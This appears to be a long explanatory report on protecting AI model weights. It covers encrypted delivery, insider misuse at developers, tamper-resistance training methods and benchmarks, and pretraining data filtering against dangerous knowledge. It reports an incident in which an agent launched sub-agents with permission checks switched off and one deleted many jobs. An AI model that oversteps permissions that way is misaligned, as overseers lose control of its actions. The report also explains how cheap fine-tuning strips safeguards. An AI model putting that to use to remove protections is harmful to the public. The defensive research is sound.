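If the customer substitutes a program that copies or retrains the model, the hash changes and the server withholds the key. This blocks fine-tuning and safeguard removal, but not prompting, scaffolds or distillation, which need only the model's answers. The approved program can contain filters and keep logs, but the developer will see those logs only if the customer agrees to share them, and customers often want their own copy for privacy. The developer can make the key expire every few weeks so that it can still withdraw the model.

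Intel and AMD already sell server processors with these features, called TDX and SEV-SNP respectively, and Nvidia has included a confidential mode in its data-centre AI processors since the H100. In 2025 Google began to offer Gemini for customers' own data centres through Google Distributed Cloud, using Nvidia's confidential mode. The features protect data and weights in these products, though some proposals would use related chip features to enforce rules on training.

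Physical access remains the main weakness. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack in which someone with physical access to a server used equipment costing less than $1,000 to recover secrets that Intel's and AMD's features should have protected. These included keys used to sign attestations, which an attacker could use to forge the proof in step 3 and obtain the decryption key on an unprotected machine. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this kind outside the scope of these features.

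A customer who receives encrypted weights has all the time and privacy needed for a physical attack. Locked cabinets and inspections help, but one successful attack would release the weights permanently, so the risk rises with each new customer. Encrypted delivery therefore suits known organisations with a reputation to lose, but is a poor way to give a dangerous model to anyone who asks.

### Insiders who never steal the model

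A developer's employees can enhance a model or remove its safeguards without stealing its weights. Some won't need to modify it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* notes that researchers often test "helpful-only" versions, which lack the public model's safeguards. A malicious employee could use one to plan a cyberattack. Limits on outgoing data offer little protection against such insiders because the weights stay on the developer's systems.

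Google says that its basic controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, deal effectively with insider misuse in the fields it tracks, and that it needs nothing further for now. Recent incidents at Anthropic give reason to doubt that access restrictions work as intended. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a digital key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic closed the route within hours of finding out, but it learned of the problem from an outside tip.

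Anthropic also disclosed a separate and larger failure on the same platforms. From May 2025 to April 2026, ai.rud.is reports, about 50,000 people who rated answers for Anthropic's suppliers used Anthropic's models with the biology filters off. Only the suppliers had vetted these raters. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped the system from recording what the filters would have caught. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

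Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff also had gaps. One employee, whose AI use the company didn't log, gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic discovered the problem only because of the damage. An employee who quietly fine-tuned a model to remove its refusals might cause no visible damage. At the time of the August report, one of Anthropic's monitors checked 25% of important actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models used tools.

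The most useful controls against this kind of insider are keeping complete records of who trains and runs each model, and requiring a second person to approve training jobs as well as any copying of weights. Both controls slow down ordinary research, where staff modify models every day.

Employees can also leave with knowledge. In a report, RAND finds that the techniques behind AI progress are much harder to contain than weights, because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A researcher who remembers how a developer fine-tuned its best model could apply the method to an open-weight model elsewhere without copying any files.

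## Can published weights be trained to resist modification?

Training can make some modifications slower and harder, but no method has yet held up under thorough independent testing. A developer that publishes its weights loses every control that runs on its own servers, so the safeguards have to be in the weights themselves. Ordinary refusal training is easy to undo once the weights are public.

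A model is tamper-resistant if its safeguards, or its lack of certain abilities, survive attempts to modify its weights. Ideally, such a model would be as useful as before and people could still fine-tune it for harmless work, but nobody could easily make it dangerous. These goals conflict. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that a developer could get strong tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise, but the model would then be useless.

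The method assumes an attacker who can change any weight but won't use a significant fraction of the computation that pretraining took, because someone with that much computing power could train a model without safeguards. So even in theory, the method is meant to make tampering take a lot of computation and can't make it impossible.

### Training against simulated tampering

Tamirisa and colleagues call their method TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. The developer repeatedly attacks copies of its own model and adjusts the original so that the attacks work less well. In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

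λ₁ · E[ H(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · R(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the set of weights after a simulated attack, H measures how harmful the attacked model is, and E is the average over a collection of attacks. R is a penalty for lost usefulness, and the two λs set how much each part counts. The penalty is

R(θ) = prediction error on ordinary text + ‖h(θ) − h(θ₀)‖²

where h is the list of activations that the model computes as it reads ordinary text, and θ₀ is the set of weights before this stage of training. The second term keeps the model's internal processing of ordinary text close to what it was.

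The developer first adds a conventional safeguard. For dangerous knowledge, this safeguard pushes the model's activations on texts about the subject towards random values. Then the two loops start:

1. In the inner loop, the program copies the model, picks an attack from the collection and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps. A step is one update of the weights on a small batch of examples.
2. It measures H on the attacked copy and calculates the gradient, the direction in which changes to the copy's weights would alter H fastest.
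3. It may repeat this with several attacks and average the gradients.
4. In the outer loop, it combines that average with the gradient of R, makes one small change to the original weights and discards the copies.
5. It repeats the whole cycle 750 times.

An exact update would require working out how a change to the original weights would affect the copy after all 64 steps, which would take a great deal of computation. TAR approximates this by treating the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights, so it can apply the copy's gradient directly to the original.

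The choice of H mattered a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for high prediction error on dangerous text after the attack, the simulated attacker did very badly for the first few steps and then quickly recovered. They got better results by rewarding high entropy, which means that the attacked model spreads its predictions widely across possible next tokens. With that choice, the simulated attacker eventually failed at every one of the 64 steps.

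The researchers tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with multiple-choice questions from the WMDP benchmark. The questions cover expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber threats, without asking for hazardous information directly. Random guessing would score 25%. The researchers tried to restore the model's knowledge with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long.

| Subject | WMDP score, no defence | With TAR, before attack | With TAR, average after attack | Best earlier method, average after attack | General knowledge score, without and with TAR |
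|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR did far better on these averages than earlier methods, but it also reduced the model's general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points, which would affect every user. Its resistance also varied by attack. TAR held up less well against fine-tuning methods that train only a small number of added weights, and against some training speeds unlike those in the simulated attacks.

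A second version of TAR, which protects refusals instead of removing knowledge, was much less effective. After fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model.

### Noise, self-destruction and sealed gates

Representation noising (RepNoise) trains the model so that its activations on harmful questions and answers look like random noise at every layer. The aim is to remove the harmful information that later fine-tuning would build on, whereas refusal training only stops the model from expressing it. The training doesn't simulate a full attack.

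Self-destructing models take a different approach, in which harmful fine-tuning also ruins the model's ordinary abilities. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe a recent version called SEAM. Suppose an attacker takes one fine-tuning step of size η along the gradient g(harm), which lowers the model's error on harmful examples. To a first approximation, the model's error on ordinary text changes by

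−η · g(harm) · g(ordinary)

where g(ordinary) is the gradient for ordinary text. SEAM trains the model until the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions. Their product is then negative, so the whole expression is positive and the error on ordinary text rises as the attack proceeds. This calculation holds only for small changes near the released weights. An attack of hundreds of steps may move the weights to a region where the gradients no longer oppose each other.

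*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) proposed weakening the training signal. The layers of Llama and Qwen models contain gates, small units that control how strongly intermediate results affect the next calculation. Each gate applies a curve called SiLU to an input u. Fine-tuning adjusts a gate's weights in proportion to the slope of the curve at u. The slope is 0.5 at u = 0 but only about −0.0004 at u = −10, so a gate with a strongly negative input hardly changes during training.

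To choose the gates, Li and colleagues briefly fine-tune a disposable copy of the model on examples from the forbidden subject and record which gate inputs rise most. They then train the original model to keep those inputs below a negative threshold whenever it processes that subject. The same training suppresses forbidden answers and preserves ordinary ones.

Li and colleagues attacked Zephyr-7B, another open-weight model, for 125 steps. The sealed version then scored 34.1% on WMDP's biology questions, against 65.4% for the undefended one. But a version trained with RMU, an earlier method that only suppresses knowledge, scored 34.8% in the same test. Tamirisa and colleagues had found that RMU models' scores rose back to 64.9% on average after their attacks. The two teams used different models, but the most likely explanation for the difference is that Li and colleagues' attacks were much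 milder, which makes their results hard to compare with TAR's.

They also tested whether sealing could stop models from learning facts about invented authors. On the largest model, the 9-billion-weight Qwen3.5, sealing gave almost no protection when the attacker trained the model on different facts from those used to build the defence. The attacker's best score, while keeping at least 90% of the model's usefulness, was 98.4% with sealing and 98.5% without. On an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the attacker scored higher with sealing (86.2%) than without (53.7%), although this measure is sensitive to when each model's usefulness drops below the 90% limit. Sealing worked better on smaller models, and three of them could still learn from harmless fine-tuning about as well as undefended models.

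"Sealing" is too strong a word for the change inside the model, because the chosen gates remained largely open to further training. On one Qwen model with 2 billion weights, the average slope at those gates fell by only about 24% on forbidden text and by 11% on ordinary text.

### How to measure resistance

A claim of tamper resistance means little without the attacker's budget. Researchers usually count steps, but a step can contain 4 examples or 64, so they also need to report the amount of data. Money is easier for outsiders to interpret. Take a model with 8 billion weights and an attack of 500 steps, each on 64 passages of 500 tokens:

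1. The attack processes 16 million tokens.
2. At six operations per weight per token, it needs about 7.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.
3. A high-end processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second would take about 32 minutes.
4. At a rental price of $3 an hour, that costs about $1.60.

Under the same assumptions, 5,000 steps would cost about $16. Even a large number of steps can therefore be cheap, though the attacker also needs data and some skill, which may well cost more than the computation.

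Researchers also measure how much harmful ability the attacker recovers. To test refusals, they count how many harmful requests the modified model answers, or grade how useful the answers are. To test knowledge, most use the WMDP benchmark. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, caution that a model's WMDP score is sometimes unrelated to whether it has lost the knowledge, and that the information often remains easy to recover.

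Evaluators need to measure a model's usefulness before the attack, to see how much the defence has reduced it for honest users, and again afterwards, to see whether the attacker has gained anything. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) searched for the settings that made Qwen3-8B most likely to answer harmful requests. In one type of attack, the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18%. The modified model rarely refused, but it was no longer capable enough to help a criminal much.

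Researchers usually take these measurements only at the start and end of an attack, which can hide how quickly the safeguards failed. *TamperTest* tracks the model throughout fine-tuning and combines the results into a score called the tamper resistance integral. This score could distinguish a model whose safeguards failed after 10 steps from one whose safeguards lasted for 400, even if both looked the same after 500.

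Whether a defence is judged by its average or worst-case result matters more than any of these refinements. An attacker can try many settings and needs only one to work, so a defence that stops 25 of 26 attacks still fails against anyone who finds the twenty-sixth.

### Claims and re-tests

An earlier version of the idea appeared in 2023, when Henderson and colleagues used a similar pair of loops to stop small language models from learning harmful tasks. RepNoise and TAR were among the first versions for modern chatbots. RepNoise's developers reported in 2024 that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after an attacker had fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR's developers originally claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and to 28 different attacks.

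According to Qi and colleagues, a team from Princeton and Google, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had begun to suggest durable safeguards as a possible way to manage the risks of open-weight models. So the team tested both defences again in December 2024, using the models that the developers had released and mostly the types of attack that the developers claimed their defences could withstand.

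Qi and colleagues tested RepNoise with its original code, data and settings, except that they shuffled the training examples. The original code had fed them to the model in the same order every time. Over five runs with different random orders, the results varied widely, and some of the attacks succeeded. Random variation alone also defeated TAR in some runs. Other small changes, such as using another standard training program or reformatting the test questions, had similar effects.

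These attacks were simple. A defence that fails when someone shuffles the data was probably fitted, perhaps unintentionally, to the exact conditions of its developers' tests. Qi and colleagues credit both teams with stating clearly what their defences were supposed to stop. They add that the defences may still make attacks harder in some cases and that later versions could improve.

The revised TAR paper by Tamirisa and colleagues now claims resistance to "hundreds of steps" and reports 26 attacks. This smaller claim is closer to what independent testers find for the field as a whole. A 2025 review by Casper and colleagues observed that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while the most that outside testers had confirmed was several hundred. In May 2026, *A Few Steps Further* examined why defences erode as training continues.

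### TamperBench

Until recently each team picked its own attacks and metrics, so nobody could properly rank the defences. In February 2026 Hossain and colleagues released TamperBench, which tests every model against the same nine kinds of tampering. Two imitate ordinary users who fine-tune on harmless data, six train the model on harmful data in different ways, and one alters the model's internal signals as it runs.

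For each combination of model and attack, a search program tried 40 settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful. It ruled out any setting that lowered the model's score by more than 10% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. A grading system then scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for a specific and convincing answer.

Researchers tested 21 models with up to 8 billion weights, five of which had added defences. Every model's score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. The most effective kind of attack averaged 0.84 across the models, and plain fine-tuning on harmful data averaged 0.82. Even harmless fine-tuning raised the scores somewhat. In a smaller trial on larger models, Llama-3-70B reached 0.93 after a type of fine-tuning that brought the 8-billion-weight version to 0.83, so size alone offers no protection.

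Hossain and colleagues tested some defended models as their developers had released them. They also applied seven defences to two Llama models and one Qwen model themselves.

| Defence, from most to least effective against harmful fine-tuning | Harmfulness after attack | Effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| TAR, as released | Worst case 0.76, against 0.88 without a defence | MMLU-Pro falls from about 45% to 18% |
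| TAR, applied by the testers | Average 0.79 on one Llama model, against 0.85; no benefit on the other two models | Not stated for this version |
| CTRL and T-Vaccine | Average still 0.70 or higher | MMLU-Pro falls to 7–9% on Llama models, from 38–46% |
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD | Average within 0.04 of the undefended model on two models | Varies |

The ranking is loose because the rows don't all report the same measure. CTRL and T-Vaccine could arguably go at the bottom, since they destroyed most of the models' abilities and still didn't stop the attacks. As released, CRL did little against malicious attacks but reduced the accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning, with an average score of 0.26 compared with 0.35 for the undefended model.

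About 8 points of TAR's 27-point loss came from the model failing to give answers in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

TamperBench is somewhat unfair to TAR because its main experiments measure whether refusals survive and don't cover knowledge removal, for which TAR's developers reported much better results. Most of the models it tested were also small. But its search for the best attack settings is a strength, since a serious attacker would search for them too. At the price worked out above, a search with 40 attempts would cost about $64.

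### Stronger attacks during training

TAR simulates attacks of 64 steps, while a real attacker can easily run 500 or 2,000. In June 2026, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* introduced PATCHER, which trains the model against longer simulated attacks.

Longer attacks are expensive because TAR starts a new one for almost every change to the original model. PATCHER runs a single attack of 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then adds the same δ to the model throughout the next 1,000 defence steps, which minimise

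α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)

L is the model's error on examples of safe answers, such as refusals of harmful requests. The first term trains the model to stay safe after an attack, the second trains it to be safe without one, and setting α to 0.5 weights them equally. PATCHER runs 15 cycles, each with a simulated 300-step attack on the latest version of the model followed by 1,000 defence steps. This takes 4,500 attack steps, whereas simulating a new attack for each of the 15,000 defence steps would take 4.5 million.

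A mathematical argument supports the shortcut. PATCHER estimates how to change the weights from a simulated attack of T(train) steps, while the real attack lasts T(test) steps. The limit on the relative error in that estimate contains a term proportional to

η · (T(test) − T(train))

where η is the size of each step. A longer simulated attack shrinks this term. Reusing δ for k defence steps adds an error proportional to only η² · k, which is small when η is small and k isn't too large. The proof assumes that the model's error changes smoothly along the path of the attack, so it explains why the method might work without guaranteeing any level of protection.

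The main tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, and an attack of 2,000 steps that could change every weight. The figures are the percentages of harmful requests on one benchmark, AdvBench, that the attacked model answered:

| Source of the attacker's harmful examples | Ordinary safety training | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as in the simulated attacks | 56.0% | 91.2% | 18.2% |
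| A second collection | 70.4% | 92.1% | 37.1% |
| A third collection | 76.1% | 97.0% | 71.4% |

The improvement is large against familiar data but nearly disappears with the third collection. This is a serious limitation because a developer can't know what data an attacker will use. Protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. Simulating more than 300 steps brought diminishing returns, possibly because the simulated attack then diverges increasingly from the real one.

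PATCHER took 2.25 hours to train, against 1 hour for ordinary safety training and 2.5 hours for TAR. A version that runs attack and defence at the same time took 1.55 hours but needed about twice as much memory. Using more computation also improved protection. When the developers simulated a new attack every 200 defence steps, the 18.2% in the table fell to 8.8%. Models defended with PATCHER could still learn mathematics from later fine-tuning, so the method seems to avoid the heavy losses that TAR causes.

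TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in this comparison, but it did best in Kuo and colleagues' test of five defences against fine-tuning. There, TAR reduced the attack success rate on a Llama model from 76.6% to 50.4%, while SEAM reduced it only to 73.4%. The results may disagree partly because of how each team set up TAR, since teams that propose a new defence have little reason to spend weeks tuning a rival's. PATCHER still needs an outside test with a broad search for attack settings, because its results, like the early ones for RepNoise and TAR, come from its own developers.

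### Modifications other than fine-tuning

Kuo and colleagues found that defences built to withstand fine-tuning can fail against simpler modifications that involve no further training.

A proposed defence called ART extends simulated tampering to one of these modifications. At each training step, ART applies several versions of the modification to a temporary copy of the model and keeps the version that makes harmful answers most likely. It then changes the original weights so that a copy modified in this way is worse at producing harmful text. A second part of the training preserves the original model's safe answers. Developers can add ART to another defence.

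On Gemma3-1B, a small open-weight Google model, ART reduced the success rate of the simpler modification from 93% to 49%. With TAR already in place, it fell from 76% to 55%. A larger Llama model shows why a developer might want both:

| Defence on Llama 3.1 8B | Successful attacks by fine-tuning | Successful attacks by the simpler modification |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
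| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67% |

ART alone gave no protection against fine-tuning, and even the combination failed in a large share of cases. ART alone also raised the Gemma model's refusals of harmless requests from zero to 11%, although adding ART to the model with TAR lowered them from 13.5% to 5%.

Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust safety will require removing harmful knowledge, because knowledge that a defence only hides can be recovered. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filters such knowledge out of the data before pretraining.

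### Is it worth raising the cost?

Qi and colleagues mention a security rating for safes called TL-15, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Such a safe can still be opened eventually, but a bank can combine it with an alarm and a guard who arrives within that time. The developer of an open-weight model can't interrupt an attack in this way, because the attacker can work in private for as long as they like. A delay is therefore useful only if it makes the attacker give up.

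Someone with a single rented processor, little training and a ready-made script may give up after several failures. TamperBench gives some idea of what defences can do against a weak attacker. In one experiment, the attacker had at most 64 training steps, and only 2% of the training data was harmful. A defence called Booster, with settings tuned for this attack, reduced the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. No version of the defences in that experiment kept the score below 0.82 against full-strength fine-tuning.

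A provider that runs the fine-tuning itself can impose similar limits, and an honest user who damages a safeguard by accident is in much the same situation. Resistant weights may therefore be more useful inside a hosted service, or as protection against mistakes, than against a criminal who has downloaded the model.

The benefit against criminals is smaller still because one skilled person can modify a model and pass copies to everyone else. The cost that matters is the cost to the most capable person willing to share, and by the earlier estimate a tenfold increase in steps would add about $14 to it. An attacker can also pick a similar open-weight model whose developer didn't add a defence.

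Whether to use a defence therefore depends mainly on what honest users lose. If TAR removes more than half of a model's score on a general test, most of them will choose another model, and the defence will protect a model that few people use. Users appear to lose much less with PATCHER. If independent tests confirm its results, developers would have good reason to add it to models they were going to publish anyway, but it would be much harder to justify publishing a model because of it. Qi and colleagues worry mainly that flawed tests create a false sense of security, and a developer who relies on such a test can't take the weights back if a better one later shows that the defence fails.

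## Does leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model work better?

Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining holds up better against tampering than the safeguards developers have added afterwards, at least for specialised scientific knowledge. But in tests on small models, training at least some of the missing ability back in cost less than $1,000 in computing.

Refusal training leaves most of what a model learned in place. *Deep Ignorance* quotes work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities. A little more fine-tuning can revive an ability that seemed gone. A model that was never trained on dangerous material has much less to revive, so an attacker has to teach it the subject, which takes suitable texts as well as computing time.

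### How a developer filters the data

For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, and Britain's AI Security Institute trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They wanted the models to lack dual-use biology, meaning knowledge that serves both medicine and weapons. Their full filter works as follows:

1. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, extracts key terms from 24,453 documents about the subject. These terms form a blocklist.
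2. A program searches every training document for the terms. About 91% of documents contain too few to matter and go straight into the training set.
3. A small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, reads the rest and estimates how likely each is to contain the unwanted knowledge.
4. The program discards documents that score above a threshold and keeps the others.
5. The developer pretrains the model on what is left, repeating a little of it to make up the lost volume.

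Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training. The researchers preferred removing too much to removing too little, so for the first 500 billion tokens they skipped the classifier and discarded every document the blocklist caught, about 8% of the total. For the last 50 billion tokens, they also used the classifier for one model, which cut the share discarded from 9.4% to 5.0%.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. But none of the models was strong for its size, because the researchers trained only until the unfiltered model answered half of the WMDP biology questions correctly. They also found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on that benchmark. In a stricter version, where the model rates each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance.

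The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the documents the blocklist was drawn from, for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added later. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful text.

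The 305 million tokens are 0.06% of those used in pretraining. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run costs about $50. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that the scarcity of data may hinder attackers more than the cost of computing, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. That is reasonable for knowledge that few people have written down, but much less reassuring if somebody has already published a suitable collection or the attacker can get an unfiltered model to write one.

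### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Filtering out whole documents is crude because a model could learn a dangerous detail from a mostly harmless article, just as OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up some French from short phrases in otherwise English pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology, training models with up to 1.8 billion weights.

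They measured the effect as a compute slowdown, which is roughly a compute-equivalent gain in reverse. Suppose a filtered model trained with computation C predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a smaller amount, C′. The slowdown is

C / C′

For the largest models, it was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token filtering. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced their biology scores but had no noticeable effect on less closely related subjects.

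A model that lacks dangerous knowledge might not be able to tell which questions to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

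### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge of a subject from a finished model. RMU, for example, scrambles the model's activations on unwanted texts, much as the first stage of TAR does, while aiming to preserve its activations on other texts. The model's answers about the subject become much worse. But pretraining doesn't store a subject in one place, and unlearning seems mostly to disrupt access to knowledge that remains in the weights.

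Rathi and Radford's unlearned model (RMU) began with a far higher error on medical text than their filtered models, but its error fell steeply as soon as fine-tuning started. To match an unfiltered model of 1.8 billion weights, the token-removal model needed 13 times as much fine-tuning as the unlearned model, while the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much.

This small advantage is hard to reconcile with the more than tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, which also filtered documents. The results probably differ partly because the studies measured different things. Rathi and Radford measured how well a model predicts medical text, which can improve as soon as the model picks up the vocabulary and style of medical papers. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether the model could answer questions, which depends more on knowing facts. A developer who claims that filtering is durable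 should report both measures.

### Deeper removal

One way to make unlearning last is to throw away the weights that may still hold the suppressed knowledge. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) does this by training a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the outputs of an unlearned model. According to *Deep Ignorance*, these experiments covered models with up to 500 million weights and attacks of up to 500 steps. The new model trained for as many steps as the original, so a developer would have to pay for something close to a second pretraining run.

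Another approach, which *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) also takes, confines chosen knowledge to parts of the network that the developer can later delete. In GRAM, from Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, every layer has a large shared block, E₁, and a small module for each sensitive subject. For an input h, the layer computes

E₁(h) + m₂ · E₂(h) + … + m_N · E_N(h)

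where each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, but in the main experiment the shared block learned from it only half of the time. Setting the module's m to 0 afterwards removes most of what the model learned about virology in particular.

Roland and colleagues confined knowledge of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the rare programming language Lisp to separate modules in a model with 800 million weights. Switching modules off worked about as well as filtering the training data, and one training run replaced five filtered ones. A provider could keep the virology module on for vetted laboratories and off for everyone else, or delete it before publishing the weights.

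GRAM also works better when the filter is imperfect. When the researchers labelled only half of the training data, the filtered models predicted the unwanted subjects as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training. GRAM models did as well as one that had completed 60%, so they still learned a good deal about those subjects. The attacks in these tests used only about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect that attacks using substantially more would restore part of the ability.

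Moving knowledge is harder once a model has learned it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) attempts this in mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks, or experts, and use only a few for each token. Keeping new dangerous data out of the original experts wasn't enough, because they still held what they had learned earlier. The model scored 68.4% on WMDP even after the researchers removed the experts meant to hold the dangerous knowledge. The full method also left a good deal of that knowledge behind, and a separate cleanup had to remove it. That cleanup needs the same durability tests as any other unlearning.

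A developer can also put texts on the unwanted subject to use. The *Deep Ignorance* researchers had an AI model rewrite such texts with errors and trained on the result, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success by training against the texts. After every 50 ordinary training steps on filtered data, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents that the filter had removed. They then counted how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size:

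| Weights in the model | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, which used slightly different settings, overcoming DETER took 20 times as much fine-tuning as overcoming document filtering. But a single high-end processor could get through the 2.09 million tokens in only about half a minute at this size. General performance fell only slightly, although the model got somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine. The more interesting result is that DETER's advantage grew quickly with scale, while the resistance from document filtering alone didn't grow at all.

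### Tests on biological models

Filtering already protects some published models that work with genes and proteins instead of ordinary language. The developers of Evo 2, which predicts and generates DNA sequences, trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, other animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, removed many viral proteins from its training data.

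In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight version of Evo 2 on 110 viruses that infect humans. The model improved a great deal on those viruses but only a little on 12 it hadn't seen, and its improvement on the unseen viruses wasn't significantly larger than when it was trained on harmless viruses that infect bacteria. They also tested whether it could recognise mutations that help an unfamiliar virus escape antibodies. It scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance, so the fine-tuning restored part of the ability, but an existing specialised tool scores 0.8.

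In March 2026 a researcher with no background in biology repeated the experiment in one weekend using a coding agent, Claude Code. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that this cost about $760 and that the agent never refused. However, the researcher had worked as an AI engineer and had access to training code that Black and colleagues hadn't had. The gain on unseen viruses again fell short of statistical significance. Righetti and colleagues consider the present risk low because other public models do better on some tasks that matter for misuse. Still, a safeguard that relies on fine-tuning being difficult will weaken as coding agents improve.

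These tests couldn't show how much ability Evo 2 had lost to filtering in the first place, because nobody had trained an unfiltered version for comparison. Maiwald and colleagues trained both filtered and unfiltered protein models, with 8 million to 3 billion weights. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral sequences but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins.

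Fine-tuning on the removed proteins then restored nearly all of the lost ability. At the prices Maiwald and colleagues assume, fully restoring sequence prediction cost about $1 to $2 of processor time for the model with 150 million weights, about $14 for the one with 650 million, and $47 to $79 for the one with 3 billion. Even the most expensive recovery took less than half a percent of the pretraining computation, in the same range as the cheap enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and studied a single design, so the finding that cost rises with model size is tentative.

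An attacker may not even need the excluded data to recover part of the lost capability. When the same researchers fine-tuned a filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it regained 63% of its lost performance in predicting viral mutations. The unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed ahead. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested Evo 2 for remaining knowledge of this kind by fine-tuning it and examining its internal activations. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* summarises the finding as showing that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers, where common techniques can recover it.

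### Supplying what is missing

A user can also put the missing information in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 new biology questions, each paired with a scientific abstract containing the answer. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstracts, but no defence survived an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

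The same would apply to a model with a search tool. *Deep Ignorance* argues that such a model adds little danger, since anyone with the tool could read the results directly. This argument holds for a single fact but is less convincing when the work requires combining dozens of technical papers, which is where a capable model would help a novice most.

The provider of a hosted model can make use of this weakness by leaving the knowledge out of the weights, keeping it in a separate database and connecting only trusted customers to it. Vaccine researchers, who need some of the same virology as a weapons programme, could then access it without needing a second model.

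### Dangers that come from general skills

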